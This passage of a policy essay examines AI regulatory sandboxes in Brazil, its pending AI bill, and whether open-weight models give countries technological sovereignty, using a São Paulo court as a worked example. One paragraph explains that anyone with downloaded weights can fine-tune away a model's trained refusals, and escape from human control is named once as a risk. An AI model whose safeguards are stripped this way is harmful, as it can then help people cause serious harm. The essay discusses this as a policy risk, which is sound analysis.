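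Their second recommendation is to learn from data protection authorities that already run sandboxes. Singapore started in 2017 and the United Kingdom in 2019. Neither set out to study AI, but both accepted some AI projects, and the British authority drew on its trials when writing guidance on AI and data protection. Colombia, Norway and France focused theirs on AI. Colombia's regulator made privacy by design and by default its main goal, Norway's wanted to help organisations develop trustworthy AI, and France's invited projects on AI in public services. These cases show that regulators can run sandboxes and get useful guidance from them, but not whether products that went through a sandbox harmed fewer people than similar products that did not.

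The third recommendation is that G20 regulators share their experience, because sandboxes take a lot of time to design and run. They could do this through a new G20 arrangement or through existing groups such as the Global Sandboxes Forum and the African Forum on Sandboxes for Data. This is sensible advice for a small authority that lacks the resources to repeat another country's mistakes, but two of the authors have a stake in it. The Datasphere Initiative, which Rossini co-founded, runs the Global Sandboxes Forum, and Moraes works at the ANPD, whose preparations the brief praises, according to Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries*.

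The IGF has hosted some of this exchange. At a December 2024 session, Moraes stressed preparation and involving interested groups, while Adam Zable described differences between European and East Asian sandboxes, according to Digital Watch's *WS #35 Unlocking sandboxes for people and the planet* (2024). Such sessions can spread practical advice but don't provide the staff needed to act on it.

The authors compared Brazil unfavourably with Europe. Brazil's AI bill (2338/2023) provided for sandboxes, but the version they read didn't define them or explain in enough detail how regulators should run them. They feared that without a shared definition, countries would write very different rules. Three of their five national examples are European, and Colombia is the only Latin American one.

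This is slightly awkward for an author who argues against imported rules, but it doesn't contradict her position, because her brief with Lara also encouraged governments to learn from one another. Brazil's Congress could borrow Article 57's question of who pays when a trial harms somebody, and answer it to suit Brazilian courts and agencies. Copying the answer as well would be a small case of the Brussels effect. Carneiro, Moraes and Rossini do not say where borrowing should stop, or which parts of the European system a regulator with fewer staff could do without.

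Their criticism of the bill also needs some qualifying, because Brazil already had a general definition of a sandbox. Complementary Law 182 of 2021, on start-ups, describes it as a set of simplified conditions under which a regulator temporarily authorises companies to test new business models and technologies. The regulator must specify how it will select participants, which rules it will suspend and for how long. The ANPD's pilot is based on this law, according to the OECD's database entry *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). But the definition centres on relaxing rules, the emphasis the brief warns against, and Brazil still lacked safeguards written for AI.

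### Staff time, favoured firms and thin evidence

Brazil's central bank has more experience with sandboxes than the ANPD, and its record gives some support to the main objections. The bank admitted seven of 52 proposals to its first cycle, which opened in December 2021. A committee with members from several departments oversaw the work and met at least 28 times, while a technical team assessed the proposals and separate groups monitored the projects. The cycle was due to end in December 2022, but the bank extended some projects until December 2024. A central bank can probably absorb that much work, but a small data protection authority would have to take staff away from complaints and inspections.

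Some of the seven places went to companies that needed little help to enter the market, including JP Morgan, the payments company Mercado Pago and Itaucard. Itaucard belongs to Itaú, one of four institutions that together held 57.8% of Brazilian credit in 2023. The other places went to less prominent companies, such as Himov, which proposed lending to older people against the value of their homes. The list does not prove that the central bank favoured large firms, and the bank rejected some proposals because they would have required a change in the law. Still, applying and reporting to the regulator cost money, and large banks already have lawyers to do this work. Admitted companies may also face lighter rules than their competitors, and customers may mistake admission for official approval. To reduce that confusion, the central bank required participants to disclose that their products were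 experimental.

Article 57 creates a similar advantage, because a company inside a European sandbox can avoid a fine that a competitor outside would pay for the same breach. Open selection and published results would reduce the unfairness, since competitors could at least use what the regulator had learned.

It is harder to establish what sandboxes achieve. Itaucard tested credit card payments through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. If such payments later became common, it would be hard to separate the trial's effect from the growth of Pix. According to its documents on the test method, the ANPD plans to track indicators that can be compared across cycles. This should show whether the three products improve, but without similar companies outside the sandbox for comparison, it will not show how much of any improvement the sandbox caused.

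Supporters of sandboxes accept part of this criticism. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of clear public reports can undermine trust and make sandboxes less effective, and that civil society and academics often have no meaningful part in them. The 2024 brief had listed participation by affected communities as a benefit. In the Brazilian pilot, academics do much of the testing and health professionals were to question the chatbot, but these are experts, not the patients or rail passengers whose data the systems use.

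### Brazil's bill and its government's experiments

The brief's complaint about Bill 2338 applies to an early draft. Since the Senate vote in December 2024, the Chamber of Deputies has been working on its own text. The bill would require strong human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Brazil's Attorney General's Office (AGU, 2025) explains in a sandbox proposal that users of these systems would have to understand what the systems can and cannot do, and know the danger of trusting their output too readily. Caldero (2026) writes in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that AI developers would also have to pay copyright holders.

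Progress has been slow. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and would first need to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro is responsible for the draft (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). By July, Congress had put off the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). According to Caldero, the bill was still in the Chamber in early November.

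The AGU's Innovation Laboratory and the development ministry have already written the AGU's *Regulatory Sandbox Reference Guide* to help agencies follow similar procedures. It supplies some of the practical detail that Carneiro, Moraes and Rossini wanted. In 2025 the AGU also designed its own 12-month sandbox to test an AI system that looks through refused social security claims, picks out people who may be entitled to a benefit after all and helps draft settlements, so that fewer cases go to court. During the trial, the AGU could suspend its requirement that staff draft legal documents entirely by hand.

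The brief did not consider one weakness of the plan. The AGU is developing the system itself, whereas in an ordinary regulatory sandbox a regulator examines somebody else's product. Two of the AGU's own departments make up the committee that decides whether to expand, revise or stop the system. Outside experts may be invited to take part, but the plan gives claimants no seat. The AGU's document also describes the tests as still to come, yet it ends by announcing "compelling evidence of improved efficiency" and shorter processing times, without giving any data.

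Lobato (2026) reports in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that the ANPD has meanwhile started to build its own AI centre, with infrastructure and specialist training for staff. Lucas Anjos, who heads technological innovation at the authority, said AI was already among the main concerns of its enforcement and regulatory teams, regardless of what happened to the bills in Congress. The centre could eventually let the ANPD do more of the testing that it now relies on the University of São Paulo to do.

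## 2026: technological sovereignty and open-weight models

The ANPD can test a company's chatbot, but many such products run on models that foreign companies own and can change or withdraw. Rossini wrote about this kind of dependence in an opinion article for the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. Her university announced the article on 3 August 2026, and this account relies on the two-sentence summary from UMass (2026).

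Writing about the competition between the United States and China, Rossini argues that the real global challenge in AI goes beyond safety to technological sovereignty, a country's ability to choose, inspect, run and replace the technology it depends on. ("Digital sovereignty" is broader and also covers data and networks.) She thinks open-weight models can give countries more autonomy than proprietary ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run it, though the developer may keep the training data and code secret. She says this autonomy will last only if international standards settle what counts as truly open. She wants those standards to cover transparency, auditability and wider access to computing power. Otherwise, a country might only replace one foreign provider with another.

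Her 2024 brief dealt with legal interoperability, meaning compatible laws that help foreign products enter a country. Technological sovereignty is a different problem, which concerns whether the country could manage if a product's maker left.

Open models were already in the news when she wrote. On 21 July, Neves (2026) reported in *OpenAI e Anthropic pressionam por controle da IA chinesa enquanto rivais avançam* that OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for controls on Chinese AI. Three days later, *Big techs defendem IA aberta após modelo chinês interromper ataque* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) covered a manifesto in which 25 companies argued that open models help innovation and let people fix vulnerabilities faster. Companies and governments were also looking for protection against American restrictions, though in *La IA de código abierto es una cobertura imperfecta*, Kwok (2026) judged open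 AI an imperfect hedge.

### What a court could do with downloaded weights

The São Paulo state court uses an AI tool to write *ementas*, the short summaries at the head of judgments that lawyers search to find precedents. The tool relies on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that develops language models and wants Brazil to depend less on foreign ones. Suppose the court replaced the tool with an open-weight model on its own servers.

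If the court ran the model itself, the most immediate change would be that its files could stay in the building. With a hosted service, the text of each judgment goes to the supplier's computers, including judgments in sealed family cases. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Velho General's *Soberania Cognitiva* (2026), an opinion piece on a Brazilian defence site, extends the point to chips and model weights, and complains that Brazil is not represented when American companies and officials settle such matters.

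The court could also keep one version for as long as it wanted. A supplier may retire or alter a hosted model, so a file that produced an accurate summary in March may produce a different one in September. With its own copy, the court could test the model repeatedly on the same file and let a university repeat the tests. It could train the model further on thousands of its own *ementas* to teach it Brazilian legal terms. The tool would keep working even if the developer went bankrupt or a foreign government banned exports to Brazil.

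Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, lists much the same advantages for businesses: control of data, freedom to adapt a model, and a choice of where to run it. Nvidia has an interest in the argument because it sells the chips that customers need to run their own models, but the advantages are real. A good contract with a hosted service could secure some of them, such as data storage in Brazil or advance notice of changes, but it could not guarantee that the service would continue if the supplier or its government decided to end it.

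### What the court would still lack

The court would not have the training data. Jornal 24 Horas' *Open-weight* (2026) notes that a developer can open the weights and still keep the data and much of the code closed. If the model described defendants from poor districts more harshly than others, the court could measure the difference by testing, but it could not trace it to the documents that caused it. The court also could not rebuild the model without the fault, so it could only try to correct the behaviour with more training.

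The court would also need computers, a point Sadki (2026) makes about health ministries in *You cannot download a data centre*. How much hardware it needs depends on the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the court would need at least eight of them to hold a single copy, plus memory to process the judgments. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit on one chip and might write good *ementas*. A large court could therefore run a model, though a small town's health department perhaps could not.

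Training a leading model from scratch is much more expensive. Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, range from US$63 million to about US$100 million for the main stage of training alone. The court would depend on the developer for the next version, because a downloaded model is not automatically updated to reflect new laws or technical improvements. It would also need engineers to connect the model to its case system, repair faults and defend the servers against attack. Public bodies already struggle to hire such people, as the capacity gaps in regulators show. A court without them would probably hire a cloud company to run the model, and could end up back on Azure. Even then, it would be better off than before, because it could move the same model to another host.

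### What genuine openness would require

Rossini's standards are meant to close some of these gaps. Transparency would require a developer to publish, along with the weights, the sources of the training data, when and how the developer filtered it, the training code, details of the later training that shaped the model's answers, and test results, including bad ones. The licence matters too, because a court cannot rely on a model if the developer may forbid its use in the justice system.

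Auditability means that an outsider can check these statements. An auditor might need to search the training data in a secure room, examine versions saved during training, or repeat the developer's tests on the same file the court uses. The developer would have to keep records for audits and let auditors publish their findings. With transparency but no auditability, the court would have to rely on the developer's description of itself, which would have been a poor guide in the Brazilian sandbox.

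The Open Source Initiative, an American organisation that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, took a step in this direction in 2024 by defining open-source AI. Its definition requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require developers to release all the data, which may be impossible when the data includes medical records or copyrighted works. An international standard would need a rule for inspecting the data that stays private.

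Companies have reasons to resist, since publishing a list of sources may invite lawsuits from authors and publishing methods helps competitors. Meanwhile, they can define "open" themselves. Folha de S.Paulo's *Amazon lança modelo aberto de IA e novo chip para acelerar tarefas* (2026) describes Ergo, which Amazon presented in December 2026 for programming and professional work, as an open model. A ministry would need to know what else Amazon had published before it could judge how much independence the model would give it. Public purchasing may be the most promising way to enforce a standard. If Brazil, Mexico and India bought only models that met it, developers would have a commercial reason to comply, though the governments would first have to agree on the wording.

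### A choice between American and Chinese suppliers

Standards matter more when there are few suppliers. The Brussels think tank CFG describes a market of closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones. Its *Towards European open digital ecosystems* says that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominate open-weight adoption worldwide, and that using them uncritically merely replaces one dependency with another. CFG is writing about Europe, but its warning matches Rossini's.

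The comparison is not quite even, because a court that has downloaded Qwen does not need Alibaba's permission to keep using it. The court does depend on Alibaba for future versions, and that became a more serious worry in October 2026, when China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on somebody else's servers. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked models are among the targets. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, foreigners could still use the best Chinese models through an API but might not be able to download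 them, which is the opposite of what Rossini wants. Maritaca AI had already asked what Brazil would do when Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

New American suppliers reduce the risk somewhat. Reflection AI, a start-up with US$800 million from Nvidia and partnerships with the US government, released its first open-weight model in October and said it performed about as well as a leading Chinese rival, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Startup de IA apoiada por Nvidia e governo Trump lança modelo* (2026). A country that can choose between Chinese and American weights is harder to pressure than one with a single source. But ownership is also concentrating. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) mentions in passing that Nvidia, which already sells the chips and finances Reflection AI, has bought Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models.

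### Belli's eight layers and Arcuri's alternative

The 2024 brief cited Luca Belli's work on data law in the BRICS countries. His *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026) defines AI sovereignty more broadly, as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. It divides sovereignty into eight layers: data, software and models, computing capacity, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety frameworks.

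Open weights help mainly with the second layer, and Rossini's standards would help somewhat with data and computing. The São Paulo court shows why the other layers matter. If a power cut stopped its servers, or a thief copied sealed family cases from them, local ownership of the model would not help. Moving files from a professional cloud company to a poorly secured public server could even make them less safe.

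Belli recommends agency, interoperability and openness rather than requiring a country to produce all eight layers itself. He calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries". In an earlier chapter in *Soberania em Inteligência Artificial* (2025), he had argued for building AI sovereignty without protectionism. He and Rossini therefore agree on openness and on the need for foreign partners. His list is more useful to a finance ministry because it shows how many separate things a government would have to pay for, but he presents all eight as necessary without showing which a poor country should buy first.

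Arcuri (2026), in *Como ter soberania digital sem uma IA nacional?*, looks for some autonomy without a national model. He proposes ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. For the court, an ontology might record that an appeal challenges a particular decision, that certain courts can hear it, and that a deadline applies. Software could then check a draft *ementa* against these facts, whichever company's model wrote it. The court would own the ontology and could keep using it after changing models.

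This would be cheaper than training a model, and the knowledge of Brazilian law that it needs already exists in Brazil. It would give little protection if every available model became too expensive or a supplier cut off access, since an ontology cannot write the summary itself. People also have to update it as the law changes. It would work best with open weights, because the court would then control both the model and the means of checking it.

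### Brazil's computers and cloud

Brazil has also chosen to fund infrastructure. Its national AI plan, presented in July 2024, provides for about R$23 billion (roughly US$4 billion at the time) from 2024 to 2028. About R$5.8 billion is for infrastructure and development, including a supercomputer that the government wanted to rank among the world's five most powerful. The largest share, about R$13.8 billion, is for innovation in companies, and about R$1.8 billion is for improving public services.

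The total would cover the estimated cost of training GPT-4 many times over, so Brazil could conceivably build its own model. Keeping up with the leading companies would be harder, because they spend such sums repeatedly and each generation of models has cost more. A supercomputer also falls in the rankings within a few years unless somebody keeps paying for new chips. Brazil would probably get more from the money by adapting open models to Portuguese and to public services, and by giving universities and small companies time on the machine.

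The plan includes a sovereign cloud, for which the government relies on its own IT companies, Serpro and Dataprev. They can keep public data in Brazilian data centres under Brazilian management, but they use technology from foreign suppliers, including Amazon and Google. This protects the data better than the service, since the government would still need those suppliers for updates and spare parts. *Soberania Digital e Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Belli, Medon and colleagues, 2025) also discusses dependence on foreign clouds, and treats sovereignty in AI as sovereignty over data.

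Few countries in the region could afford a similar plan. *Soberania Digital no Brasil* (2026) looks for lessons in Uruguay, in Mexico's promised supercomputer and in India Stack, a set of public digital systems for services such as identity and payments. Paraguay or Bolivia might do better by sharing a neighbour's supercomputer, which would also be a practical way to broaden access to computing, as Rossini asks. They would then depend on Brazil or Mexico, so they would need guaranteed computing time and some role in running the facility.

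### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest objection to open weights concerns misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a weapon, but the results of this training are stored in the weights, so someone with a copy can train it further on examples of compliant answers until it stops refusing. A company that hosts a model can also scan requests and close users' accounts, but it can do neither when people run a downloaded copy themselves. CFG says users can remove the safeguards with minimal effort. Even the industry letter that Nvidia published states that released weights are beyond the developer's control. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, adds that the developer cannot monitor what people do with an open model on their own hardware.

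The risk of open-weight models is hard to separate from their benefit. The São Paulo court wants a copy that nobody abroad can switch off, but nobody can switch off a criminal gang's copy either. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can correct the next version but cannot withdraw the released one.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026) reports that, at the frontier, closed models still outperform open ones on the most demanding tests, though open ones can be cheaper, faster and easier to adapt. The gap gives governments a matter of months to see what new models can do before the weights of similar models are available to everyone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes the risks as largely unaddressed.

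*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. A model that writes court summaries but gives no real help to a weapons maker could be free to download, while only approved researchers might examine a more dangerous one. This is more sensible than a single rule for all models. A ban would also be difficult to enforce against copies already in circulation, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether governments could implement one and how it would affect digital sovereignty. But if American or Chinese officials alone decide which tier a model belongs in, Latin American governments will again be living with rules they did not help to write, and they may reasonably suspect that commercial interests influenced the decision.

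### Catastrophic risk as a Latin American priority

That suspicion is part of a regional debate about whether to prioritize catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Brazil and Chile accepted in principle that the danger exists when they became the only Latin American countries to sign the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The declaration acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Rossini's report on the Mercosur workshops, held two weeks after the summit, described security and risk as part of the Global North's debate.

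Those who put other problems first have a good practical case. A regulator with a small staff can do something about a welfare system that wrongly refuses claims, but it has little influence over how a company in California trains its next model. Measures against distant risks may also have drawbacks for the region. Folha de S.Paulo's *Pedido de freio no desenvolvimento de IA por big techs aprofunda disputa* (2026) reports that experts warned of a barrier for smaller countries when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026. China's ambassador called the American companies' position a Cold War tactic. A slowdown that also restricted open weights would make countries that lack their own models more dependent on the companies that have them.

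A pandemic or large cyberattack would spread beyond the countries that build AI, and poorly funded hospitals would cope worst. Countries with little influence over AI also have reason to seek more, preferably together. Levy Daniel argued in 2025 for regional cooperation on AI safety, and Sequera Buzarquis, who rejects imported regulatory models, still wants common safety thresholds.

Safety and sovereignty conflict when a developer is deciding whether to release the weights of a very capable model, because a government that gets the most advanced system this way has to accept that everyone else will get it too. The conflict is much smaller for most public services, since a court or clinic can often use a model far less capable than the most advanced ones. Rossini's phrase "not simply safety", as the university reports it, is compatible with this position, but the summary contains no rule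 for models that are dangerous to release.

Some spending would serve both aims. The engineers and computers that let Brazil run a model also let it test one for bias, security flaws and dangerous abilities before a ministry adopts it. With its own results, Brazil could argue about which models are safe to release instead of having to take the word of the developer or another government.
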